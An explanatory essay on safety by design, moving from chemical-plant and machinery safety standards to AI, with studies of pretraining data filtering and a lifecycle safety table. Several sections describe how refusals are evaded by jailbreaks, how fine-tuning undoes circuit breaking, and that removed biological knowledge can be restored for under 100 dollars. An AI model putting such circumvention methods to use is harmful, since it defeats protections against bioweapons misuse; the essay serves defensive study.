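# Safety by design in AI development, and how to staff the safety teams that carry it out

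## What safety by design means and where the idea comes from

Safety by design is the principle that a product's makers should remove or reduce its hazards through their choices about what to build and how to build it, and should keep doing so from the first concept until the product goes out of use. Engineers developed the idea for chemical plants and machinery. Regulators of privacy, computer security and online services later applied it to software, and AI developers have since inherited both the idea and some confusion about what the phrase covers.

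A garden lamp shows the basic thought. If the lamp runs on mains voltage, a live cable crosses the lawn, and sooner or later somebody drives a mower over it. The maker can fit a breaker that cuts the current in a fraction of a second, and can print a warning on the box. Or the maker can build the lamp to run on 12 volts, so that a severed cable can't give anyone a dangerous shock. A breaker can stick, and few people read boxes. The low voltage protects the gardener who has never thought about electricity at all. (A transformer at the house end still takes in mains current, so some of the hazard has only moved. That happens often.)

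In the lamp example, the mains voltage in the cable is a *hazard*, a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Both definitions come from ISO 12100, the general machine safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) republishes unchanged. A *design measure* is a choice that removes or reduces a hazard, such as using a 12-volt supply. An *added safeguard* is a protection placed around a system that still has the hazard, such as the breaker. In AI, leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data is a design measure, and filtering the model's answers is an added safeguard.

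### Kletz and the chemical plant

In 1974 a temporary pipe between two reactors failed at a chemical works in Flixborough, England. Forty tons of hot cyclohexane vapour escaped and exploded. The explosion killed twenty-eight people, according to NSPE's *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*, and would have killed far more on a weekday instead of a Saturday.

In the 1970s, process engineers controlled hazards with better procedures, more interlocks and quicker emergency response. Trevor Kletz, who worked for the British chemical company ICI, looked instead at whether the hazards needed to be there. In a 1977 lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", he asked whether plants needed so much flammable or toxic material, whether a less hazardous material would do the same job, and whether the process had to run at such high temperatures or pressures. Dennis Hendershot, a process-safety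 engineer who tells the story in the chemical engineering magazine CEP (2012), adds that Kletz first called the approach "intrinsically safer", then changed it to "inherently safer" because the first term already described certain kinds of electrical equipment.

For plants like Flixborough's, the answer to the first question was no. Kletz explained in a later conference paper, *Inherently Safer Plants*, that these plants held so much hot liquid because little of the raw material reacted on each pass. Most of it went round repeatedly, getting what he called "free rides". This inefficiency made the plants dangerous, and a better process would have reduced the danger.

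Kletz sorted the ways of reducing a hazard at its source under a few headings. *Intensification* means using less of the dangerous material, ideally so little that it hardly matters if all of it leaks. *Substitution* means using a safer material. *Attenuation* means using the dangerous material in a less dangerous form, for instance diluted or chilled. The last heading is the elimination of (hazardous) equipment or operations. Kletz put "hazardous" in brackets because he thought engineers should get rid of any equipment they didn't need, since every extra part can fail and needs maintenance. Later handbooks call much the same set minimize, substitute, moderate and simplify.

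His examples are often small. A waterworks can control the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of the sulphuric acid it once used. If an operator injects too much gas, the excess doesn't dissolve, so nobody can overdose the supply. In another plant, two valves on different floors took two men to operate, which left room for misunderstanding, so engineers moved one valve next to the other.

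The industry took the idea seriously only after a second disaster. In 1984 methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, leaked from a plant at Bhopal in India. It was an intermediate, a substance made in one step of a process and used in a later one, and the plant stored it because storage was convenient. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, if the operators had used it up as they made it, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank. Many companies cut their stocks of such intermediates within a year.

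Kletz used the term "inherently safe" strictly. A water spray is an *active* protection because someone or something has to turn it on, and the valves may not open. Fire insulation is *passive* because it works without anyone doing anything, but Kletz did not consider it inherently safe, since it can fall off or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. The inherently safer choice is a material that doesn't burn. Hendershot is less strict about borderline cases. A reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction could be called inherently safer or merely passive, and he says the label doesn't much matter if the design is appropriate.

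Neither man thought that designers could remove every hazard. Petrol is useful because it burns, so a refinery can't make its product nonflammable; it can only hold less of it at a time and use sounder equipment. A change that reduces one hazard may also increase another or create a new one, so according to CEP, a process should be called "inherently safer" only with respect to a named hazard. Both points apply to AI. A model that can explain how viruses spread is useful to a public health department for the same reason that it might be useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Kletz asked his colleagues only to make a low inventory one of their aims. In the past, he wrote, they had not consciously thought about it and had accepted whatever quantity the design called for.

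### The order of precedence

Machine designers turned the same preference into a rule. ISO 12100 sets out the order in which a designer must try ways of reducing a risk. It applies, for example, to a packing-shop press in which a motor drives a steel plate down onto the flaps of a carton to glue them shut. A worker feeds in the cartons by hand, so the plate could crush the worker's hands.

The designer begins by setting the limits of the machine: who will use it, for what, and with what "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Such misuse is use that the designer didn't intend but that is predictable from ordinary human behaviour, such as a worker reaching in to straighten a crooked flap while the press is running. The designer then identifies the hazards, estimates the risk of each and decides which risks need reducing. Throughout, the designer assumes that any hazard left without protective measures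 will sooner or later hurt someone. This assumption holds even when there are no accidents on record, and the text that Standards Malaysia published warns designers against treating few accidents as a sign of low risk.

Reduction follows in three steps:

1. **Inherently safe design.** The designer shortens the plate's stroke until the gap above the carton is too small for a hand, or limits the force so far that the plate would stall harmlessly against a finger. If the glue sets under light pressure, the problem may end here.
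2. **Safeguarding.** Suppose the glue needs real force. The designer then encloses the plate behind a guard with an interlock, so that the press can't run until the guard is closed and stops if anyone opens it. A two-hand control is another option, though it protects only the person whose hands are on the buttons and does nothing for a colleague standing alongside.
3. **Information for use.** Warning signs, operating instructions and advice on training deal with whatever risk remains. The designer may not use them as a substitute for the first two steps.

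The steps follow this order because properties of the machine tend to stay effective, whereas "even well-designed safeguarding can fail or be violated" and users may ignore instructions. The first step is also the only one that can eliminate a hazard.

Two more details of the rule matter for how AI developers have used it. The designer moves down a step only when it is not *practicable* to eliminate the hazard or reduce its risk enough at the step above. The method therefore depends on someone's judgment of what is practicable, usually made under a deadline. ISO's committee ranked the considerations for that judgment, with the machine's safety first, followed by its ability to do its job, its usability, and its cost. The committee also noted that an acceptable design can stop being justifiable once newer technology allows an equivalent machine with lower risk, so designers have to revisit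 the judgment even when the machine hasn't changed.

Makers of medical devices follow the same order under a different standard, ISO 14971. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, a guide from the British standards body, gives the example of a single-use device. Ideally the manufacturer designs it so that nobody can use it twice; a printed warning against reuse is the least preferred option. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) makes this sequence a legal duty for medical devices. If the risk left after these steps is still unacceptable and further control is impracticable, under ISO 14971 the manufacturer may weigh that risk against the medical benefit. If the benefit doesn't outweigh the risk, the manufacturer must change the device or restrict its use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients. If that fails, BSI writes, development "must be abandoned".

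The machine committee is now trying to cover AI in its standard. ISO's draft *Safety of machinery* (2025) adds the type of data behind an AI component to the limits designers should consider, and lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI among the reasons a machine may malfunction. The national bodies rejected that draft, as they had an earlier one, over issues including guards for moving parts and the meaning of "tolerable risk". IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised* reports that a third draft went out for comment in the summer of 2026 while the 2010 edition remained in force.

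### From machinery to software

Ann Cavoukian, the privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, developed *privacy by design* in the 1990s and later set it out in seven principles. Part of it applies Kletz's idea to personal data, which a company can't leak if it never collected it. Cavoukian added an emphasis on defaults, so that a person who never opens the settings page still keeps her privacy. The machine standard already ranked the designer's measures above the user's, but most software companies at the time expected customers to find the right settings themselves.

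Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, extended the approach from data to people's treatment of one another. It began work on its Safety by Design initiative in 2018, in consultation with technology companies, charities, parents and young people. eSafety's *Safety by Design* rests on three principles:

- **Service provider responsibility.** The burden of safety should never fall solely on the user. Providers should assess the risks of online interaction in advance and "engineer out potential misuse".
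- **User empowerment and autonomy.** The dignity of users is central. Providers should give people tools to manage their own safety and should set privacy and safety to the most secure level by default.
- **Transparency and accountability.** Providers should publish how they enforce their rules, along with yearly figures on reported abuse, so that outsiders can judge what works.

In a factory the hazard is a moving plate, but on a social network it is mostly other users. Under eSafety's *Safety by Design Principles*, the provider's role is to make its service less likely to "facilitate, inflame or encourage" what they do. Many of the steps under the first principle, such as moderation procedures, reporting channels and protocols for dealing with the police, are added safeguards or plain administration by Kletz's standards. Julie Inman Grant, the commissioner, uses the seatbelt as her model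 of built-in safety. Kletz would presumably have objected, since the car still moves at speed and the belt works only if the passenger fastens it. "By design" had come to mean that the provider considers harm early, takes responsibility for it and is open about what it has done, which is a looser standard than removing hazards at the source.

In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance on *secure by design* software, together with the FBI, the National Security Agency and partner agencies from six other countries. Software makers had for decades shipped flawed products and left customers to install the patches, and the agencies wanted them to take responsibility for their customers' security. Some of the recommendations are design measures in the strict sense. A *memory-safe* programming language, for instance, rules out a whole family of errors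 that attackers exploit, so programmers no longer have to catch each one. Others concern defaults, such as ending the use of factory-set passwords that attackers already know. The agencies also addressed company leaders directly, because they believed engineers can't put security first if executives reward only speed.

These software versions all move responsibility for safety from the person who uses the product to the organisation that makes it. The argument for this is partly about fairness and partly practical, because a provider can change a default once for everyone, while millions of users would each have to learn about the danger and act on it. However, providers may protect people from things they want to do. eSafety's second principle, which covers tools and choices for users, partly addresses this concern but leaves open how much a user should be able to switch off.

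### Three senses of the phrase in AI

People who write about AI use "safety by design", or "safe by design", in three senses, and they often slide between them.

"Safety by design" has three senses. The first is an order of precedence, in which developers change the system itself first, then add safeguards for the hazards that remain, and use warnings and instructions last. The second is a discipline that a developer keeps up over the whole life of a system. Yakymets's *Towards Safe-by-Design Artificial Intelligence Systems* comes close to both. It defines the concept as applying methods to minimise hazards early in the design process, and pairs each phase of AI development with safety work. For example, while one group gathers training data, another gathers data about safety and runs a *hazard analysis*, a structured search for the ways in which the system could cause harm. If the finished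 model isn't good enough, the developers diagnose the fault and repeat the process. In the third sense, the phrase describes a system that its builders have proved or constructed to be safe, ideally with a mathematical guarantee.

From here on, "safety by design" means the order of precedence and the lifelong discipline together, because each is weak without the other. A developer could review safety at every stage and document it thoroughly, yet still respond to each new danger by adding another filter. If a developer applied the order of precedence only at the start, its safety decisions could become outdated as the model gained new tools and users nobody had anticipated. Safety by design in the sense of provable safety is more demanding, and no developer of a general-purpose model can claim it today.

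### How a company makes a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model is a single system that can write, translate, program, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. Companies develop these models in roughly six stages.

*Data collection* comes first. The developer gathers a very large amount of text, usually with images and code, from the web, books, licensed archives and the output of earlier models. Staff and software then remove duplicates, junk and some kinds of harmful material.

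In *pretraining*, the developer feeds this data to a neural network, a mathematical structure with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. The network predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. This process repeats over trillions of fragments, on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The network learns grammar, facts, some ability to reason, and other abilities and tendencies that nobody specifically asked for. It can then continue almost any text, but it is not yet a dependable assistant.

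*Post-training* turns it into one. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, then has it attempt tasks. People, other models or automatic checks score the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights further to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. During this stage the model learns to follow instructions, use tools such as a web browser, and refuse certain requests.

During *evaluation*, the developer tests what the model can do and how it behaves, partly by *red teaming*, in which testers try to make it misbehave so that the developer can find and fix faults. At *release*, the developer may offer the model in an app, sell other firms access so they can build products with it, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model. *Monitoring* continues for as long as the model is in use. Staff look for misuse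 and faults, and use what they learn to change the model or its successor. The stages overlap. For example, companies evaluate models while still training them.

Most firms that sell AI products join this sequence late. A small company that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model had no say in the training data. It can still make design choices about what the app is for, which tools and records the model can access, who may use the app, and what happens when a conversation goes wrong.

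The sequence also shows where the comparison with engineering is weak. Kletz's designer knew what was in the tank. An AI developer chooses the data and the scoring but does not program the model's abilities directly, and discovers some of them only during evaluation or after release. Yakymets lists a related unsolved problem, which is that developers carry out the safety analysis on data that may not represent the endless variety of situations the system will meet. A developer that discovers a hazard late is tempted to handle it with a safeguard, because the expensive stages of development are already over.

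### Why the principle raises a staffing question

Kletz saw that a company's structure could keep good designs from being used. His example was Higee, a compact rotating machine for distillation, which separates liquids by boiling. It worked, held far less hazardous liquid than a conventional column, and could halve the cost of the distillation equipment. Yet very few plants installed it, even within the company that invented it. Distillation equipment is a small part of a project's total cost, so a project manager stood to gain little from Higee, while risking a delay if it gave trouble. Kletz thought the big companies should have bought one or two units each to learn from them, with the company as a whole covering the risk. But many had reorganised around separate businesses, and he observed that they might no longer have a central department able to recommend or fund such a purchase.

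An AI company can be in the same position. A safer design takes the group that trains the model more time and sometimes reduces the model's performance, while the benefit goes to users, the public and, in some later year, the company. Following Hendershot's advice to "start early in the lifecycle and never stop" therefore requires people who are present when colleagues choose the data, who can recognise a hazard in a field such as virology or psychiatry, and whom a manager with a launch date can't simply overrule. eSafety first asks a provider to name the individuals or teams accountable for user safety. Under its third principle, transparency and accountability, it also asks the provider to build user safety into the role of everyone who works on the product. Companies have found it hard to do both, because employees can easily neglect a responsibility that everyone shares or leave a separate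 safety team out of decisions.

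## Is a protection designed in or added on?

A protection is an added safeguard, rather than a design measure, if the hazard would still be there after the protection failed or was removed. For example, if someone removes the breaker from the garden lamp's circuit, mains current still crosses the lawn. Running the lamp on low voltage is a design measure, because nobody can remove the low voltage without building a different lamp.

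This test doesn't depend on when the developer built the protection, which team built it or how well it works. That makes it useful, because "by design" easily comes to mean anything a company planned before launch.

### Five cases

Suppose a developer leaves papers on how to make a virus spread more easily out of a model's training data. The model then lacks that knowledge, so a clever question can't bring it out and no filter has to catch it. This is a design measure, and about as close as AI comes to Kletz's "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". But anyone who can train the model further can add the knowledge, and a user can supply it for a single conversation by pasting text into the prompt.

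*Refusal training* is an added safeguard, although it also looks like a design measure because it changes the model itself. During post-training, the developer trains the model on dangerous requests paired with polite refusals until it reliably refuses, but the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining gives a model its capabilities more or less indiscriminately, that post-training mostly makes them usable, and that a capability is extremely hard to remove once it is there. Users get around refusals with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts worded to evade the training. People who hold the weights can undo the refusals with a little *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

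That verdict depends on the hazard being dangerous knowledge. The answer changes if the hazard is a tendency, such as insulting people or agreeing with a user's delusions, because a model doesn't need particular facts to behave that way. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier experiments in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. After safety training, these models sometimes resisted certain attacks less well than models that had seen the harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that leaving data out works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies. For a tendency, training the model to behave differently may be the closest thing to a design measure that a developer has. Chemical engineers likewise call a process inherently safer only with respect to a named hazard.

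An *output filter* is a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks the bad ones. Even if one team builds the model and the filter together from the first week, the filter is still an added safeguard, because the model gives the bad answers when the filter is off. If the weights are public, users can run the model without it. Early planning may well produce a better filter, but it doesn't change the model behind it.

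With an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks by running programs and opening files, whether a protection is designed in or added on depends on how its machine is connected. An agent with no network access can't send a customer's records to a stranger, but people use "no network access" to describe two arrangements. In one, the machine has no network connection at all, so there is nothing to fail, and somebody would have to come and install a connection. In the other, the machine is online and a firewall rule blocks the agent's traffic, so one mistake in the rule can open the connection.

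For the agent, whether a protection is designed in also depends on what counts as the system. The model alone is as hazardous as before, since it would behave the same way on another machine, but the model combined with its computer, tools and permissions may no longer be able to do the harm. A small firm that can't retrain the model can only change this wider system, where choosing the tools is as much a design decision as choosing the voltage.

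The test works least well on a *companion chatbot*, a product that acts as a friend or partner, when the chatbot ends each session after an hour unless the user changes the setting. If the hazard is a lonely person talking until four in the morning, the limit addresses it, but only for users who keep the setting and don't open a new session. Suppose instead that the product encourages dependence because the developer scored its training conversations by how long users stayed. The limit is then an added safeguard, and the design measure would be to stop rewarding the model for holding people's attention. The default still matters, because for the many users who never open the settings page, it is how the product works. Its strength depends on who can change it, so a setting that a thirteen-year-old can change with one tap protects less than one that needs a parent's password.

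In these awkward cases, the hazard is absent but could come back. Knowing who could bring it back, and how much that would cost them, is more useful to a developer than classifying the protection as designed in or added on. Researchers have begun to estimate that cost in dollars for filtered training data.

### What delay costs

The argument for acting early has three premises: early changes cost less, design measures don't depend on a safeguard working every time, and developers can foresee the hazards. The first two are of little use without the third, because developers can't design out a hazard they haven't thought of.

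Software engineers have long treated it as a law that mistakes cost more to fix the later they are found. They usually claim that a requirements mistake that costs one unit to fix immediately will cost five during design, ten during coding and fifty during testing. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for the evidence. Nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) or to his related work, which drew on large systems of the 1970s. Menzies and colleagues also checked nine studies that a 2004 paper had listed as supporting the rule, and found that only Boehm's book used real project data. Several of the others were fictitious examples, and one was a pen-and-paper exercise.

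They then tested the rule on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged the time they spent on each defect. A requirements mistake took a median of 13 minutes to fix at the first review and 24 minutes in system testing. Design mistakes took 11 and 13 minutes, and coding mistakes took 10 and 13. Almost none of the differences were statistically significant. The one clear increase was threefold, for planning errors that developers caught when testing individual units of code.

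The result is strong evidence against the rule as a universal law, but a weaker guide to AI. All 171 projects used the same development method, which stresses careful review, and the institute that created it employed two of the paper's four authors. The median team had six people and finished in about two months. The data end before delivery to the customer, so they exclude recalls, lawsuits and injured users, and they don't account for the severity of defects. Menzies and colleagues suggest that the old rule may still hold for foundations that everything else depends on, such as the basic design of an aircraft carrier, whereas its radar displays are easy to change.

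A model's pretraining data is that kind of foundation. O'Brien and colleagues spent less than 1 percent of their training computation on filtering the data. A developer who wants the same result after training has to repeat the whole run or fall back on a safeguard. The claim about cost looks right for this part of the system, but because of how companies make models, not because of Boehm's curve. A firm that builds a tutoring app on somebody else's model is closer to the 171 projects, since it can often change the app's instructions or default settings in an afternoon.

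Delay may also cause problems that are harder to see. Engineers call the extra work that a shortcut creates later *technical debt*. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies, identifies 31 types of this debt in AI systems, and links them to 6 safety concerns and 12 security concerns. Many of these debts stay hidden and spread from one part of a system to the next. One type is the undeclared consumer, a program that relies on a model's output without the knowledge of the model's developers. When the developers correct the model, the other program breaks. Debts like this could make a late repair cost more, but a list of them doesn't show how much more. The review is better evidence that the problem exists than that it grows at any particular rate.

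### What the filtered models could still do

Safeguards have to work every time. O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether developers could avoid that requirement by leaving knowledge out of a model. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model processes. They trained one model on unfiltered text, and for the others they first removed text closely related to biological weapons.

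To find that text, they had another language model list telltale terms from about 24,000 documents. A program then searched the training data for those terms, and more than 90 percent of documents passed without further review. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could review the rest and restore the harmless ones. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, a little over 8 percent of the pretraining documents.

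The researchers measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself. A test-taker can score 46 percent on the set just by picking the longest of the four answers each time. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge outside biology, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

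O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated capabilities. However, their models were modest and weaker than other open models of the same size, and the strict filter removed a lot of text whose value standard tests might not measure.

Next the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of weapons-related biology for up to 10,000 steps. Each step is one round of adjustments to the weights. Earlier protections, which developers add after pretraining, had generally failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the post-training methods in the comparison.

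The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. Even this quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material. The filtered models gained no weapons knowledge. So a customer who only wants to adapt a model to her own documents can accidentally undo a safeguard like circuit breaking, but she won't accidentally restore knowledge that the model never had.

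Filtering did not stop models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude, a commercial model, to write 1,000 questions, and the filtered models answered them well when given the scientific abstract that contained each answer. An agent with a search tool could find such a passage on its own, but a person with the same tool could also find and read it, so the model may add little. Circuit breaking did help here, and a developer can use it together with filtering. No defence in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

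Rathi and Radford later tried a finer filter that removed single words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. On medical text, their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger. The filter made the model slightly worse at biology, which is closely related to medicine, but they detected no loss in less related subjects.

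A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still answer questions about it. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another answer named cancer as a possible cause of dry lips. In a real product, the developer would have exchanged one hazard for another. After refusal training, the model trained without medical words and phrases refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary ones. But the model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer that removes knowledge may therefore still need an added safeguard, and the method of removal affects how well that safeguard works.

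A newer experiment is less comforting because the filtering was cheap to undo. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. As in the medical experiment, larger models lost more ability, and performance on other proteins barely changed. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the proteins they had removed. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, full recovery on the most expensive task cost between $47 and $79 in computing.

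Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that an attacker who already had a suitable set of texts could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than 100 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues had expected getting the texts to be the obstacle, and noted that the dataset and test questions they relied on had cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. For proteins, this obstacle is small because most of the sequences are public.

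The filter's effect also differed widely between virus families. In the largest protein model, most of the lost ability concerned retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The model lost almost none of its ability to predict mutations in the family that includes influenza. A developer who reported only the average would overstate the filter's effect on influenza.

The premise about dependence still holds, provided the developer controls who can fine-tune the model. A design measure spares the developer from catching every bad request, but someone with the weights, the data and a modest budget can reverse it, and needs to succeed only once. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and controls who may fine-tune them, leaving the knowledge out achieves most of what Kletz would have wanted. If the company publishes the weights, the measure delays misuse and deters people who lack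 the skills or the data. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models, or to the data that would restore the missing ability.

### The problem of foresight

The premise about foresight is hard to defend for AI, because developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the risks change again with fine-tuning, new tools and new settings. A firm that builds on another company's model may not learn that the model has changed.

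Rathi and Radford recall an early case of an unexpected ability. The developers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, trained it on English pages. A few of those pages contained scraps of French, such as an English speaker quoting a French phrase, and the model learned some basic French from them. A model could learn about a hazardous subject in the same way, and a filter that looks for documents *about* that subject would let the scraps through.

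Bronwyn Howell (2026), in *Is “Safety by Design” Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World?*, takes the objection further. She writes about Australia's law against social media accounts for children under 16, not about AI, but her reasoning would apply to any new product. She argues that makers can't know a new product's harms in advance, because they and its users discover its effects together. People added safety matting to playgrounds only after children got hurt, and they later noticed that children who had learned to play in very safe playgrounds became overconfident elsewhere. She also objects to how safety by design distributes the burden. The law now requires social media companies, which didn't build their services for children, to do more than take users' word about their age, though the companies may choose how. She thinks age checks at sign-up intrude on most users' privacy and autonomy.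 When a product harms one identifiable group, she would prefer an explicit prohibition at that point, with some duties on users and on the adults who care for them.

Howell's point holds for the first playground but is weaker for the second, whose builders knew about falls and could put the matting in from the start. Much of what worries people about AI also involves known kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues could rely on the decades-old knowledge that certain biology is dangerous, without predicting which abilities their models would develop. A developer of companion chatbots can likewise learn from what is known about gambling machines and lonely teenagers. Anticipating a kind of harm is often enough to justify a design measure, even when nobody can describe the particular accident.

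Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data isn't always possible. A model learns to find and fix software faults from the same material, so a developer can't remove only the dangerous part, as it might with papers on viruses. For this skill, the developer will have to rely mostly on safeguards and on limiting what the system can access.

Developers can address harms that nobody foresaw by continuing to revise the system. Lee and colleagues propose that developers maintain a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and update it with the results of each round of testing and monitoring. Suppose the staff of a tutoring company discover that pupils have begun confiding in the app about self-harm. They can add a safeguard that same week, such as a message that directs the pupil to a counsellor. For the next version, they can revisit the design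 and ask whether a maths tutor needs to hold open-ended conversations late at night. If it doesn't, they can remove that feature instead of relying on the message.

Revision answers Howell's point about learning by doing, because it is learning by doing with an obligation to act on the lesson. But it only works if the company can change or withdraw the product, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights. It also requires somebody to suffer the first harm, or come close. That may be tolerable for a confusing menu, but it is a poor way to learn about an engineered virus, so the argument for acting on rough foresight is strongest where the possible harm is most severe.

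### Guarantees, and machines without goals

Some researchers want to avoid the cycle of finding and fixing flaws altogether. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a programme in which developers would show quantitatively that a system will stay within stated limits.

The approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it won't. For a program that balances supply and demand on a power grid, the world model would describe the grid, the specification would set bounds on voltage and frequency, and the verifier would check the program against both.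 A powerful AI system whose workings nobody understands could write the program, because people would rely on the proof instead of having to trust the AI system.

A proof about a power grid covers only the grid as described in the world model. It doesn't cover events the mathematicians left out, such as a contractor cutting the wrong cable. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty, and that operators can watch for events it didn't predict and switch to a simpler, safer mode. This is plausible for a power grid. But a general assistant affects the world mainly by talking to people, so the world model would have to cover how people react to what they read.

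Writing the specification may be harder still. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, records that researchers from control theory, machine learning and neighbouring fields could not find a single concise definition of safety. They could formalise a rule that a car never exceeds the speed limit, or that a small drone doesn't hit the ceiling. But a robot that spills water does more harm in the home of a person who needs care than in a laboratory, and this sort of harm has no obvious formula. The participants also found that proofs scale badly to large systems. In computer vision, researchers often prove that a system withstands tiny, mathematically convenient changes to an image, but a car has to cope with rain and fog.

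Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, has since worked on a different design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data and assign each a probability. A second part would use those theories to answer questions and give the uncertainty of each answer. The system would have no goals and no means of pursuing any. By the removal test, this would be purely a design measure, because the hazard is a machine that pursues its own goals, and this system would have none for a safeguard to restrain.

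To build a predictor without goals, a developer would have to train a system whose answers follow the evidence even when a different answer would please the user or improve a score. Nobody knows whether a very capable predictor would remain free of goals, since models have developed many abilities that their developers didn't intend. Its answers could also influence events even if it had no goals. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may help cause the failure.

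A simpler objection is that a customer could put the goals back. If she repeatedly asks the Scientist AI which action is most likely to raise her profits, has a short program carry it out and feeds in the result, she has built an agent. Bengio and colleagues would rather use the Scientist AI as a check on other systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and software blocks the action if that probability is too high. In that role it is an added safeguard, since the agent remains dangerous without it.

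Work on both ideas has progressed, mostly outside the big AI companies. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into a programme on guaranteed safety that Dalrymple directed, and in 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build the Scientist AI. The participants in Alur's workshop still considered the main problems unsolved, and thought companies gave them low priority because safety is hard to turn into revenue. In the near term, developers are more likely to guarantee the safety of parts of a system than of a whole general-purpose model. For instance, a developer might prove that the program controlling an agent's permissions never lets the agent delete a backup, but rely on weaker evidence for everything the agent says.

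## Safety work at each stage of a system's life

Nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose model is safe, so its developer has to keep looking for hazards for as long as the model exists. Almost any company will agree to this principle, because it doesn't by itself require anyone to do anything specific. A company puts it into practice by giving each stage of the work a safety task, a written output, a named owner and a condition for moving on.

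Each stage of safety work needs an output, an owner and a condition for ending the stage. The next team can check the output, and the owner is accountable if the work isn't done. The condition matters most under pressure, because without one the stage ends when the launch schedule requires it.

Authors divide a system's life in different ways. Dash, Choudaha and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising AI Safety*, use five stages, from inception to the period after deployment, and match risks and governance measures to each. With seven stages, the developer of a general assistant might fill in the scheme like this:

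| Stage | Safety task | Written output | Owner | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Decide what the assistant is for and how it could hurt someone | Hazard analysis, with requirements | Product lead | Every serious hazard has a requirement |
| Data | Remove harmful material and record where the rest came from | Data record, with the results of spot checks | Data lead | Spot checks stay under an agreed limit |
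| Training | Reward the wanted behaviour and watch for the unwanted | Log of problems and of changes to the scoring | Training lead | No unexplained rise in behaviour that the requirements forbid |
| Evaluation | Test every requirement and try to break it | Test report, failures included | Evaluation lead | Every requirement passes, or a named person accepts the shortfall in writing |
| Release | Decide who gets the assistant, with which tools and settings | Safety case | Executive who signs the release | The case holds for this use and these users |
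| Operation | Watch for harm and respond to it | Incident log | Operations lead | To stay in use, warning signals remain within their limits |
| Retirement | Close access and secure the weights | Retirement plan, with lessons for the successor | Product lead | No other product still depends on the model |

Teams must also use what they learn in the later stages of the table to revise the earlier ones. If the operations staff see the same failure every week, the hazard analysis should include it and the next training run should address it.

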